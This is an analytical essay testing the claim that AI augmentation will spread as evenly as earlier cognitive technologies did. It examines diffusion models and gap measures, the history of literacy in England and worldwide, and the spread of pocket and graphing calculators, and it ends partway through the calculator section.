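# How evenly past cognitive technologies spread, and what that predicts for AI augmentation

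## The argument from precedent and how to test it

A cognitive technology is a tool or taught skill that extends memory, calculation, communication or reasoning, such as literacy, the pocket calculator, the internet or the smartphone. Each of these started with a small group, usually richer or better schooled than their neighbours, and then spread through the population. This process is usually called diffusion.

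AI augmentation means a person doing more or better mental work with an AI system's help, as when a clerk drafts a letter with a chatbot or a programmer hands part of a job to a software agent. Many people who expect AI augmentation to be egalitarian argue from precedent: earlier cognitive technologies began with a few people and eventually reached nearly everyone, so AI will too. This argument combines a claim about history, that literacy and phones did reach nearly everyone, with an inference that AI resembles them in whatever made them spread. Either part could be wrong even if the other is right.

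### Who makes the argument

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made the argument from precedent most confidently. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes four stages in the life of every information technology. At first it works badly and only an elite can afford it. Then it works a little better and is merely expensive. Next it works quite well and costs little, and finally it "works extremely well and is almost free". Kurzweil placed the mobile phone of 2005 between the last two stages, and recalled that ten years earlier, taking out a portable phone in a film marked a character as rich or powerful.

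On this account, technologies spread because they become cheaper. Kurzweil estimates that the performance a dollar buys doubles about every year in all information technologies, so the price of a given level of performance halves. In Gonzalez and Kurzweil (2011), *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between ‘haves’ and ‘have nots’?*, a high-school student worried about a split between haves and have-nots. Kurzweil answered by pointing to the mobile devices that Chinese farmers and many Africans already carried, and spoke of "deeply democratizing technologies".

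The 2005 book also makes a forecast that can now be checked. Kurzweil put the lag between expensive early adoption and cheap, near-universal adoption at about ten years, and expected it to fall to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025. Another of his claims is harder to test. He wrote that information technologies are expensive and confined to an elite only while they do not work very well. If someone points to one that works and is still expensive, a defender can always reply that it does not work well yet.

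Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also argues from price, but with a faster decline. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and compared this with Moore's law, the rule of thumb for computer chips, which he put at a doubling every eighteen months. Over three years, something becomes a thousand times cheaper at the AI rate and four times cheaper at the Moore's law rate. He thought AI might turn out like the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy and whose gains are "very widely distributed". In *The Gentle Singularity*, also from 2025, he expected the cost of intelligence to end up near the cost of electricity.

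Yet Altman does not think falling prices settle who benefits. In *Three Observations* he wrote that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined", that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong, and that a remedy might be a "compute budget" giving everyone on Earth a lot of AI to use. The later essay made it a goal to keep superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes the same aim company policy, committing the firm to spreading the benefits as widely as possible. Such goals are a reason to think someone will try to spread the benefits, but they are not evidence that the benefits will spread unaided. People who quote Altman for the optimistic half of the argument tend to leave out his doubts.

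The philosopher Allen Buchanan's *Cognitive enhancement and education* counts literacy, numeracy, computers and the practices of science as cognitive enhancements, alongside the drugs and brain implants that usually go by that name. *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement* (Andersen, 2012), an interview with Buchanan, summarises the historical claim that literacy and mobile phones spread rapidly across classes after elites had at first monopolised them. Buchanan said that whether new enhancements would do the same depends on the kind, and that surgical implants, high-end brain-computer links and the genetic engineering of embryos would presumably be very expensive and could bring serious inequality.

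Buchanan was more hopeful about cheaper kinds of enhancement. In the full interview, *Why Technology Will Enhance Our Brains* (2012), he observed that Wal-Mart was selling more than 130 off-patent drugs at four dollars for a month's supply. He suggested that governments might subsidise a useful enhancement for the same reason they subsidise schools, and noted that phones had reached hundreds of millions of people faster than anyone had imagined. But he cautioned that "some technologies do diffuse slowly", and that inequality can follow when they do.

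Buchanan also gave a reason why the first people to get a technology might want it to spread. A computer is worth more to its owner because hundreds of millions of others have one, and a lone reader in an illiterate world would gain something but live in a much poorer world, as he put it in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012). This argument works for technologies people use to communicate, but it is weaker where people compete. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, defined a positional good as one whose value depends on others not having it. They held that most mental abilities are not purely positional, but allowed that economic competition could push people into using an enhancement just to remain eligible for a job.

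Bostrom and Sandberg, both then at Oxford, are more cautious than the other three and mostly set out what we would need to know to predict whether cognitive enhancement will widen inequality. Their definition of enhancement covers external systems as well as changes to the brain, and they judged that computing had so far produced the most dramatic advances, so their analysis applies easily to present-day AI systems. They argued that the effect on inequality depends on whether enhancement is expensive "like good schools" or cheap "like caffeine", how fast it spreads, how much training people need to get full use from it, and what governments do about price and access.

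All the optimistic versions share a weakness, which is that their precedents, such as literacy and the mobile phone, were chosen because they spread. A list chosen by a different rule, such as every major technology for which records exist, might be less encouraging. The cross-country record of 25 technologies since about 1800 is therefore better evidence than two or three famous successes.

### Four questions inside one word

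"Egalitarian" can mean at least four things, and a technology can be equal in one sense while being very unequal in another.

Access means whether a person can get the technology at all. Price is the obvious barrier, but there are others. Bostrom and Sandberg noted that people who want an enhancing drug often need a doctor willing to prescribe it, so the drug goes to those with connections and good information.

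Even when a technology spreads widely, people may have very different versions of it. Joseph Ting, a public-health academic, raised this with Kurzweil in *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014). Kurzweil had written that there were about six billion mobile phones and about a billion smartphones. Ting accepted his point about affordability but replied that it did not close the gap between the latest iPhone and a basic Nokia that could not go online, or between fast networks and slow, patchy ones. Both devices count as a phone in the statistics. Ting expected the best and worst versions to improve but the gap between them to remain.

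Altman's own figures help quantify this objection. Suppose every level of AI gets ten times cheaper each year. Then someone with a hundredth of another person's budget can buy today the level of AI that the richer person could buy two years ago, for the same number of uses. The delay stays at two years for as long as the budgets differ a hundredfold, however cheap AI becomes. Altman's first observation was that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, with no limit in sight to what extra money can buy. Kurzweil's fourth stage, in which the product works extremely well and costs almost nothing, fits a product that eventually stops improving. If more money always buys a better model, only older models reach that stage.

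How much a two-year delay matters depends on what the technology is for. A two-year-old AI system may be good enough for translating a letter but not for outbidding a rival who has the new one. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow worried about an "enhanced rat race" in which people with an enhancement find, a few years later, that newcomers have much better ones. He made the worry conditional on, among other things, whether people can update what they have. They usually can with software, which makes the problem milder than it would be for a gene edited before birth.

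The third question is how much a group uses a technology once it has arrived. Intensity of use measures this relative to the size of the group or of its economy. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 adults, 9,000 of whom have an account with the same chatbot. If one town sends it 200,000 messages a week and the other sends 20,000, access is the same in both, but intensity is 20 messages per adult per week in the first town and 2 in the second.

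The last thing to test is who ends up better off. Michele Loi, then a researcher at the University of Minho in Portugal, argued in The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* (2015) that enhancements could be cheap, open to everyone and still widen inequality. Loi's model was information technology, which fell sharply in price and reached nearly everybody. But it multiplied what highly specialised thinkers could produce while replacing routine office work, and it pushed people with middling skills into cleaning, food service and home care, where a computer adds little to anyone's output. The essay is a short opinion piece that relies on other people's research in labour economics, so it shows only that this could happen. That is still enough to show that universal access doesn't guarantee equal benefit.

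The displaced workers lacked what economists call complements, the other things a person needs to benefit from a technology, such as schooling, electricity or a suitable job. Technologies that need fewer complements spread more easily, and mobile phones need far fewer than spreadsheets. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, mobile phones spread in poor countries partly because voice calls require no literacy, people learn to make them quickly from one another, and the benefits are immediate.

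Gains can also be larger for low performers. Bostrom and Sandberg distinguished the gap between rich and poor from the gap between the cognitively gifted and everyone else. They cited tentative evidence from drug studies that enhancement helps low performers more, perhaps because high performers are already near their biological best. A technology that helped the less able most but reached the rich first could narrow the ability gap while widening the wealth gap. Altman expects that experts who embrace the new tools will probably still be much better than novices.

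Kurzweil likes a comparison that leaves all four questions unanswered. He told the student that a child in Africa with a smartphone has access to more information than the president of the United States had fifteen years earlier. That may be true, and it describes real progress, but it compares a poor child now with a powerful adult then, and equality is about what people have at the same time. Kurzweil does not promise equal incomes. In PBS's *Will technology help or hinder*, he expected "variance in income" to persist beside a large stock of free, open-source designs. The critic David Honigmann called him "a master of all sciences except politics" in a review of a later book, which dismissed the fear that elites would hoard the new abundance.

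### Two ways to measure a gap

Even for access alone, how evenly a technology appears to have spread depends on the measure. The point gap is the difference between two groups' adoption rates in percentage points, and the ratio gap is one rate divided by the other. If 50 percent of one group and 25 percent of another use the internet, the point gap is 25 and the ratio gap is 2. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country or group, so one group's lag behind another is the difference between their arrival dates.

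These measures can disagree for decades, and a small model makes it plain why. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last people join. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

share of the group using the technology = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, the share of a group that will ever adopt; r is the growth rate; t is the year; and m is the year in which the group reaches half its ceiling. In this example r is 0.4, so use grows by about half each year at first and takes eleven years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. In the first case, both groups have a ceiling of 100 percent, and the follower is exactly ten years behind the leader. The second case is the same except that the follower's ceiling is 60 percent.

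| Years since leader reached 50% | Leader | Follower, no ceiling | Point gap | Ratio | Follower, 60% ceiling | Point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 12% | 0.2% | 12 | 48 | 0.1% | 12 | 80 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.8% | 48 | 28 | 1.1% | 49 | 46 |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 76 | 7.4 | 7% | 81 | 12 |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 48 | 2.0 | 30% | 68 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 | 1.1 | 53% | 47 | 1.9 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 98% | 2 | 1.0 | 59% | 41 | 1.7 |

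For the follower without a ceiling, the point gap grows from 12 to 76 between the first row and the third, and a reporter could fairly write that the divide is six times as wide. Because the ratio drops from 48 to 7 over the same ten years, another reporter could fairly write that the poor are catching up. The process itself has not changed, and the follower is ten years behind throughout.

The ratio between the two groups moves in the opposite direction if it compares the shares of people without the technology. When the leader is at 50 percent, the share without it is about twice as high in the follower group. When the leader reaches 98 percent, it is 28 times as high. Both ways of calculating the ratio are correct, and the choice between them can determine whether the gap seems to widen or narrow. One reason to care about the share without a technology is that lacking it is worse once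 most people have it. Bostrom and Sandberg pointed out that in a society built around reading, an illiterate person loses many opportunities that did not previously require literacy.

The ceiling in the second run has little effect at first. When the leader is at 50 percent, the gap is 48 points without the ceiling and 49 with it. When the leader is at 88 percent, the gaps are 76 and 81 points, and the ratio is falling in both runs. After that, the gap closes in the run without the ceiling, while in the run with it the gap settles at 40 points and the ratio at 1.67. A missing complement could cause such a ceiling. For example, if 40 percent of a group cannot read, a text-only tool cannot reach more than 60 percent of that group at any price.

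### What would count for and against

Early on, the point gap widens and the ratio falls whether or not the follower ever catches up, so neither is evidence for or against the argument from precedent. A better test is the number of years between the leader reaching a given level of adoption and the follower reaching it. If the follower is only delayed, that lag is ten years at every level. If the follower's adoption has a 60 percent ceiling, the lag is about eleven and a half years at 10 percent adoption, twelve at 30 percent and fourteen at 50 percent. A lag that lengthens as adoption rises therefore counts against the argument, and a steady or shrinking one counts for it. Most surveys are too imprecise to distinguish eleven and a half years from twelve, so the test is of little use until the follower approaches 50 percent. AI chatbots reached the general public only in late 2022, and much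 of the world is still at adoption levels where the two histories look alike.

Kurzweil's shrinking lag would narrow the widest gap between the two groups only if adoption within each group did not speed up by the same factor. In this model the gap peaks at tanh(r × lag / 4), where r is the growth rate and tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. At the same growth rate, a ten-year lag gives a peak of 76 points, a five-year lag 46 and a lag of two and a half years about 24. If adoption runs twice as fast in both groups while the lag halves from ten years to five, the gap still peaks at 76 points but closes sooner. The shorter lag would still help, because the lag is also the average number of years of use that each member of the following group misses. Missing those years can do serious harm. Kurzweil's own example of falling prices is AIDS drugs, which went from tens of thousands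 of dollars a year per patient to nearly a hundred in poor countries, and he added that millions had died because rich countries were slow to share them.

The argument from precedent is stronger if the delay before the version most people have matches the best one is short and shrinking. It is weaker if that delay holds steady in a field where people compete, or if the best version is never on general sale. The argument also requires that once people have similar access, they come to use the technology with similar intensity. If a past technology reached everybody in a good version but most of the gain still went to people who already had the right schooling and jobs, that would undermine the argument's conclusion even though its premise held.

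The precedent's relevance to AI depends on why earlier technologies spread. Kurzweil credits falling prices. But Bostrom and Sandberg described literacy as something modern societies force on their citizens, directly through compulsory schooling and indirectly through heavy penalties for those who cannot read, and Buchanan thought similar public subsidies might spread future enhancements. If low prices closed the earlier gaps, AI's falling price is a good reason to expect the same again. Where schools, laws and public money closed them, the spread depended on government choices, and AI's falling price does not mean governments will make similar choices again.

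## Literacy

Literacy is a good test of whether falling prices or public provision made a cognitive technology spread, because books became cheap long before most people could read them. It was also the slowest of the four technologies to spread. Buchholz (2022), using figures from the World Bank and the statistics site Our World in Data, put the share of the world's people who could read and write at 12 percent in 1820, barely over 20 percent in 1900, 42 percent in 1960, 70 percent in 1983 and 87 percent by the early 2020s. The share rose by about a tenth of a percentage point a year over the nineteenth century and by 1.2 points a year between 1960 and 1983.

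UNESCO puts adult literacy at 88 percent in 2024. According to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, 739 million adults and young people still lack basic literacy skills, two-thirds of them women. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used that count in September 2026. Six in ten illiterate adults live in sub-Saharan Africa or in Central and Southern Asia. Most developed countries have reached 99 percent literacy, while Buchholz gave rates of 31 percent for Mali and 35 percent for South Sudan.

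Long series like this one combine sources that measured different things. In Our World in Data's *Literacy rate* (2026), the world estimates up to 1970 come from a history published by the OECD, and the early ones often counted a signature on a marriage document as proof of literacy. From 1970 the figures come from UNESCO, which defines literacy as being able to read and write a short sentence about everyday life, and the surveys often rely on people's own reports of whether they can. The source changes while the series is rising fastest, so some of the increase between 1960 and 1983 may come from the change in measurement. The share of people with at least some basic education rose more smoothly, from 17 percent in 1820 to 33 percent in 1900, 49 percent in 1950 and 86 percent in 2020, according to Voronoi's *The World has Made Substantial Progress in Increasing Basic Levels of Education*.

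### Three centuries of English signatures

England has an unusually long record of who could write. The historian David Cressy counted how many witnesses in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century church courts signed their statements and how many made a mark, usually a cross. Hailwood's *‘The Rabble that Cannot Read’?* summarises the results for the seventeenth century. Nearly all gentlemen could sign, as could about 60 percent of tradesmen and yeomen (wealthier farmers), but only 15 to 20 percent of labourers and poorer farmers could. Among women of all classes, the figure was about 10 percent.

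From the late 1830s, a new law required every bride and groom to sign or mark the marriage register, so the state itself collected signatures. Vincent's *The Modern History of Literacy* gives figures for men and women over more than 250 years. The first two rows below are rounded.

| Period | Men who signed | Women who signed | Point gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1600s | 33% | 10% | 23 | 3.3 |
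| Mid-1700s | 65% | 40% | 25 | 1.6 |
| 1841–45 | 67.4% | 51.1% | 16 | 1.3 |
| 1913 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Male literacy passed 50 percent between the mid-1600s and the mid-1700s, and female literacy did so around 1840, about a century or more later. The gap had closed by 1913, which supports the argument from precedent, but several generations of women died before it narrowed.

The lag between classes was longer still. *The End of Literacy* (Vincent, 2009) describes a national sample of nineteenth-century marriage registers in which almost all skilled artisans were literate, but only about a fifth of unskilled labourers could sign. About the same share of labourers could sign two hundred years earlier. The comparison is rough because the documents and occupational labels differ, but it suggests that literacy spread through the middle of English society for two centuries while hardly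 reaching the bottom. Then, within about 70 years, nearly everyone who married could sign.

Today's poorest countries are far behind even this record. About a fifth of English adults could sign their names around 1650, and about half could around 1750. Mali's literacy rate of 31 percent falls between the two, which puts the country roughly three centuries behind England, to the extent that signatures and survey answers can be compared.

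### What a signature proves

A signature proves that a person could write their name on one occasion. Historians treat it as evidence of reading because children learned to read before they learned to write, so a person who could write could almost certainly read. Hailwood explains that writing lessons usually began when a child was about seven or eight, which was also when poor families took their children out of school to work. Many people who signed with a cross could therefore probably read, and counting signatures probably undercounts readers most among the poor.

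*Reading, Writing, and Initialing* (Hubbard, 2015) argues that London women who signed legal statements with their initials instead of a cross had begun learning to read. By that measure, reading had spread much further down the social scale than writing. *The Rabble that Can Write* (Hailwood, 2023) goes further and sorts what people put on documents into nine grades, from a full signature down to an indistinct scrawl.

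Someone who made a mark instead of signing may still have been able to write. Cressy (1977), in *Levels of Illiteracy in England, 1530–1730*, found a grammar school governor who kept making a mark in the minute book while the other eleven governors signed. The share of people who signed also varied by type of document. In the diocese of Norwich in the 1630s, 32 percent of yeomen failed to sign as witnesses, but 61 percent failed to sign their wills, which people often made when they were ill.

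Some people could sign their names but read or write little else. Vincent reports that nineteenth-century studies of prisoners and schoolchildren found large differences in how well people understood what they read and how fluently they wrote. The share who signed is best taken as a minimum for the share who could read and close to a maximum for the share who could write anything useful.

### Cheap books

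Printing is a test of whether falling prices spread literacy. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated how many manuscripts and printed books Western Europe produced over thirteen centuries. Our World in Data notes that the region produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century. Buringh and van Zanden thought that output rose after the mid-1400s probably because books became cheaper and more people could read.

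Their figures cannot show how much each of those two causes contributed, because they estimated literacy from book numbers and prices. They assumed that a 1 percent fall in the price of books raises purchases by about 1.4 percent, and attributed much of the remaining growth to new readers. Suppose the price halves and the number of books per person quadruples. Cheaper books alone would multiply purchases by 2 to the power of 1.4, or about 2.6, so they would attribute the remaining factor of about 1.5 to higher literacy. A different assumption about how buyers respond to price would give a different number of readers. The results are fairly close to estimates from signatures, which is some reassurance, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* judged the early price data too sparse to mean much.

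By the eighteenth century, the price of print was no longer the main obstacle to literacy. Vincent describes reading primers that sold in huge numbers and had a large second-hand market, and popular booklets that cost little more than a drink in a public house. Yet the share of Englishmen who could sign their names barely changed between the mid-1700s and the 1840s.

A child's time remained expensive. James Lackington, who grew up poor and later wrote about learning to read, had to leave a day-school when his mother could no longer spare twopence a week. Families also lost whatever the child could have earned, and the industrial revolution raised that cost by offering cash wages to boys and girls who had previously done odd jobs at home. In Leicester, where framework knitting was expanding fast, male literacy fell from 68.6 to 61.8 percent in the two decades after 1810, before it started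 rising again. So learning to read became more expensive for poor families while books were getting cheaper. Kurzweil's argument from falling prices leaves out the cost of the time people need to learn to use a technology.

### Churches, parents and the state

Some churches had found a way around this problem much earlier. Sweden's Church Law of 1686 required tests of whether families could read the Bible, and parish ministers kept the records. A study of one rural Swedish parish found that its six hundred families owned four hundred ABC books and at least 650 catechisms in the early 1720s. The campaign taught only reading, which was cheaper to teach than writing, and women could teach it to children too young to be much use at work. It also gave people with no commercial use for reading a reason to learn. Vincent names Denmark, Finland and Geneva as other places where most men could make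 out a simple text by the end of the early modern period, when the male rate in much of the rest of Europe was below a quarter.

Governments announced mass schooling long before they could deliver it. In 1717 Prussia issued a plan for national schooling that it could neither pay for nor administer, and several other states did the same over the next few decades. England first subsidised elementary schools in 1833, committed in 1870 to providing them everywhere, and made attendance compulsory in 1880. France required communes to set up boys' schools in 1833 but did not make instruction free until 1881 or compulsory until 1882. Spain passed a modern schooling law in 1857 but took another century to carry it out properly.

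Vincent disputes Bostrom and Sandberg's claim that modern societies force literacy on their citizens, at least for the leading countries, where he holds that "compulsion was made possible by consent". Most of the couples who married in the early 1840s had left school before the first English school subsidy, yet two-thirds of the grooms and half of the brides could sign their names. Their parents had paid for lessons or arranged them at home. In 1870, up to half a million English parents may still have been paying untrained teachers, partly because these teachers were cheap and fitted their hours around the local demand for labour. Most children were already in school when the law began punishing the few parents who kept theirs away.

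This is a strong case against crediting compulsion, but public money still played a large role. Subsidies, church schools and, late in the century, free places made school cheaper for the poorest families, who were the ones still catching up. In the Russian province of Voronezh, where peasants had little help from the state, only 16 percent of men could read and write at the end of the nineteenth century. Of those, 39 percent had learned in the army, 34 percent from other villagers, 21 percent on their own and just 6 percent in a school.

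Literacy spread much faster in countries that started late and built mass schools than it did in England. Our World in Data's *Literacy* (2013) reports that in many countries in North Africa and the Middle East, less than a third of the older generation can read, compared with more than 90 percent of the young. It also reports that literacy grew fastest worldwide in the decades after 1950, when basic education became a global priority. Incomes were also rising in many of these countries, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of schools. But in England, where parents paid for lessons, male literacy rose from a third to two-thirds in about a century and then stalled for another ninety years. No country with a working system of free schools seems to have stalled at that level for so long.

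### Keeping people from reading

Some governments have worked to keep literacy from spreading. In 1830 North Carolina's legislature made it a crime to teach an enslaved person to read or write, or to give them a book or pamphlet. The legislators wrote in the law's preamble that reading and writing tended to make enslaved people dissatisfied and to produce rebellion. The law still allowed teaching arithmetic, which was useful to slaveholders and presumably seemed less dangerous. Several other Southern states passed similar laws around the same time, and South Carolina had punished teaching enslaved people to write as early as 1740.

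In 1870, five years after abolition, roughly 80 percent of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with about 12 percent of white Americans. According to Our World in Data, the gap closed around 1980, more than a century after the anti-literacy laws ended. Segregated and badly funded schools, which Black children attended for most of that time, also delayed progress, and they too were the result of decisions about who should learn.

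Buchanan's lone reader would gain if others learned to read, but slaveholders already had plenty of readers to correspond with, and they expected each enslaved person who learned to read to threaten their control. Buchanan's argument fails wherever the people who have a technology also have power over those who lack it.

Milder versions of the same thinking appeared in England. Hill's *Counting signatures*, a review of Cressy's book, linked the stagnation of literacy after 1660 to an upper-class belief that the revolutionary decades had shown the danger of educating the lower orders too much. Britain later used a stamp duty on newspapers to price political journalism out of poor people's reach. Parliament cut the duty to a penny in 1836 and halved the tax on paper a year later, after finding that suppressing the radical press only won it support.

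### Why it took so long, and why it still spread

Adult literacy rises slowly even when a government teaches every child to read, because most people learn in childhood and few illiterate adults ever learn. Suppose a country's adults are spread evenly over fifty years of age, none of them can read, and every child learns from now on. The adult literacy rate then rises by 2 points a year, as each year one literate age group replaces an illiterate one. It reaches 100 percent in fifty years, or somewhat less where the young outnumber the old. World literacy rose by 1.2 points a year in its fastest period, more than half that rate. In nineteenth-century England each generation was on average about 20 points more literate than the one before, and elderly people who could not read still lived among schooled neighbours until after 1945. Phones do not face this limit, because a person can buy one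 at any age.

People who could not read could still get some use from writing if someone in their household could read. Between 1839 and 1914, an average of 25 percent of English and Welsh brides and grooms made a mark instead of signing the marriage register, but at least one of the two could sign in 85 percent of marriages. The two witnesses were usually close relatives, and if they are counted too, only one wedding in fifteen had nobody who could sign. Vincent therefore calls England a literate society by 1837.

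By the same figures, illiteracy was also concentrated in particular couples. If people had married without regard to literacy, neither spouse would have signed in about 6 percent of couples (25 percent of 25 percent). The real figure was 15 percent. Part of the excess comes from pooling districts and decades with very different rates, and the rest from people marrying within their own class. Families where neither partner could read benefited least from sharing.

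Literacy spread because parents wanted it, even before they could easily afford it, and because churches and then governments eventually paid for schooling that the poorest could not afford. It also became more useful. Postmen, policemen and railway workers needed to read, and their jobs were secure and sometimes came with pensions. Penny newspapers and picture postcards gave almost everyone something to read or write.

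Literacy did little to change who held which job. Most English children who learned to read in the nineteenth century had much the same kind of occupation when they married as their less literate parents. The share who rose from the working class into white-collar work tripled in the second half of the century, but only to 3.8 percent. Vincent blames the lack of a route into secondary school. By then, the advantage came from combining literacy with secondary schooling, which few working-class families could get.

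### Equal schooling, unequal reading

According to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026), a literacy rate shows how many people can read simple sentences or write their name, but not how many can fill in a job application or follow health instructions. In many low-income countries, a large share of second-grade pupils cannot read a single word of a short text, so attending school does not guarantee even these basic skills.

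The World Bank introduced a stricter measure called learning poverty, the share of children who cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. It combines two groups by counting every child who is out of school as unable to read:

learning poverty = share out of school + (share in school × share of pupils below the minimum level)

With 10 percent of children out of school and 60 percent of pupils below the minimum reading level, learning poverty is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 64 percent. Children already in school account for 54 of those 64 points. Enrolling the remaining 10 percent would lower the total by only 4 points if 60 percent of them also fell below the minimum.

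The first estimate of learning poverty among 10-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries was 53 percent. The World Bank's *New target takes aim at global learning crisis* set a goal of halving that rate by 2030, and projected that it would fall only to 43 percent if past trends continued. Instead it rose to 57 percent before the pandemic and 70 percent after it, according to UNICEF's *70 per cent of 10-year-olds in 'learning poverty'*. The 70 percent is a 2022 estimate of how far school closures had raised the rate. The Bank was still using it in April 2026, when Nannyonjo's *What happens when communities help children acquire foundational skills?* (2026) cited "more than 70%". UNESCO's figure is lower, at four in ten children below minimum reading proficiency, according to RRI's *International Literacy Day 2026* (2026). Most of the world's children live in low- and middle-income countries,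 so the two figures can hardly measure the same skill at the same age.

UNESCO's youth literacy rate of 93 percent is compatible with either estimate of learning poverty because the two measures differ. The youth rate covers people several years older and often relies on their own reports of whether they can read a single sentence, whereas learning poverty is based on tests of understanding. Many of the children in learning poverty will eventually count as literate, but they will have learned late, and some will never read well enough to learn much from a book.

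In rich countries, where almost everyone went to school, reading ability still varies widely, and the differences have grown. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested adults in 31 countries and economies in 2023. *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (OECD, 2024) found that in most countries the literacy scores of the lowest-scoring tenth of adults had fallen since the previous round, while those of the top tenth had improved. Singapore and the United States had the widest gaps between these groups. Across the OECD, 18 percent of adults lacked even the most basic proficiency in any of literacy, numeracy or problem solving, according to a summary on the Luxembourg site lifelong-learning.lu.

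Adults with highly educated parents outscored those with poorly educated parents by 50 points in literacy. The survey's main proficiency levels are 50 points wide, so this is the difference between, for example, finding one piece of information in a short text and combining several from a longer one. The comparison does not separate the effect of parents reading to their children from the effects of income, neighbourhood or inherited ability. But the gap exists even though all of these adults grew up with cheap books and most had free and compulsory schooling.

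## Pocket and graphing calculators

Learning to read takes a child years, but anyone who knows what multiplication is for can learn to use a pocket calculator in a few minutes. The main obstacle to its spread was therefore price. In 1971 Bill Hewlett, co-founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard (HP), challenged his engineers to shrink the firm's desktop scientific calculator to fit his shirt pocket. The HP-35 went on sale the next year for $395. Market researchers had forecast at most 1,000 sales a month, according to the HP Memory Project, a site on the history of HP's machines, but sales soon passed 10,000 a month. The Whipple Museum's *Pocket Programming* puts first-year sales at more than 50,000, and the Computer History Museum's *Power in Your Pocket* puts them at more than 100,000.

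John Minck, who wrote a narrative history of the company, recalled that the price was "easily within the reach of every engineer", but most people were not engineers. The table converts prices into hours of work at the average hourly pay of American production and non-supervisory workers. Prices and wages are rounded.

| Year | Model | Price | Average hourly pay | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
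| 1972 | HP-35, scientific | $395 | $3.90 | 101 |
| 1974 | Texas Instruments SR-50, scientific | $170 | $4.40 | 39 |
| 1976 | Texas Instruments TI-30, scientific | $25 | $5.10 | 5 |
| 1990 | Texas Instruments TI-81, graphing | $110 | $10.20 | 11 |
| 2004 | Texas Instruments TI-84 Plus, graphing | $150 | $15.70 | 10 |
| 2024 | The same TI-84 Plus | $120 | $30 | 4 |

The price of a scientific calculator fell almost sixteenfold between 1972 and 1976, or by about half each year, the rate Kurzweil claims for information technology in general. Calculators that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide cost about $10 by the end of the 1970s. Suydam (1981) reported in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* that prices had settled and that availability was less and less of an issue.

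Ting's objection about basic and advanced phones has little force for calculators, because a $10 calculator and a $100 one give the same answer to a multiplication. Calculators also need few complements. They run without a network or a subscription, and the user needs only a battery and enough arithmetic to know which key to press.

### Who had one

The best early figures on access come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that the US government gives to large samples of schoolchildren. Suydam reports that 75 percent of 9-year-olds, 80 percent of 13-year-olds and 85 percent of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or had one they could use. *Calculators in Testing Situations* dates the survey to 1977–78, only five or six years after the HP-35 appeared. English men took about two centuries to go from one-third literate to three-quarters. Results from smaller surveys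 of the same period varied a good deal. More than 90 percent of 220 households in a Florida study had a calculator, but only 68 percent of the Missouri children in another study had access to one.

A national average can hide a wide gap between rich and poor. If 95 percent of children in the richer half of the country had access to a calculator, an average of 75 percent means that only 55 percent of the poorer half did. The largest possible gap shrinks as the average nears 100 percent. At 95 percent overall, at least 90 percent of the poorer half must have access. Given the prices, American children probably reached that level quickly, but we can't tell from the NAEP averages for 1977–78 how unequal access was before then.

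The record for poor countries is much thinner. The standard questionnaire of the Demographic and Health Surveys, a main source on what households in those countries own, covers radios, bicycles and telephones but not calculators. The international school tests cover few of the poorest countries and leave out children who are not in school. So there is no good way to estimate the calculator's adoption lag in Mali, though a rough estimate is possible for literacy. A worker earning a dollar a day would have needed 25 days' pay to buy the TI-30, which cost an American five hours' pay. Many people in poor countries probably first owned a calculator as a feature of a mobile phone, and surveys of phone ownership don't record that separately.

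### Owning one and using one in class

Schools adopted calculators more slowly than households did. In 1979, researchers interviewed a random sample of 194 teachers in ten Missouri school districts. Suydam reports that 84 percent thought calculators should be available to children in school, but only 35 percent had used them in mathematics lessons, ranging from 14 percent of primary teachers to 62 percent of senior high school teachers. In 1990, teachers still reported that 47 percent of fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) and 22 percent of eighth-graders were never asked to use a calculator in mathematics class, according to *Calculators and Computers*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES).

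Many adults feared that children with calculators would never learn arithmetic. In a 1979 survey that Suydam describes, 67 percent of educators and 88 percent of parents and school board members wanted pupils to learn pencil-and-paper methods before they used calculators. Only 40 percent of the educators and 19 percent of the parents and board members would have let slower pupils use them. Under that approach, the children who found calculation hardest would be the last to get help with it. Most of the Missouri teachers disagreed, and thought slow pupils should have calculators because they would probably never learn to compute otherwise.

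### The calculator that stayed expensive

Graphing calculators, which draw the curve of an equation on a small screen, became affordable much more slowly than scientific calculators. The hours of work needed to buy one fell from 11 in 1990 to about 4 in 2024, a little under threefold in 34 years, while the hours needed to buy a scientific calculator fell twentyfold in four years. The TI-84 Plus is the same machine it was in 2004, so buyers were not paying for improvements.

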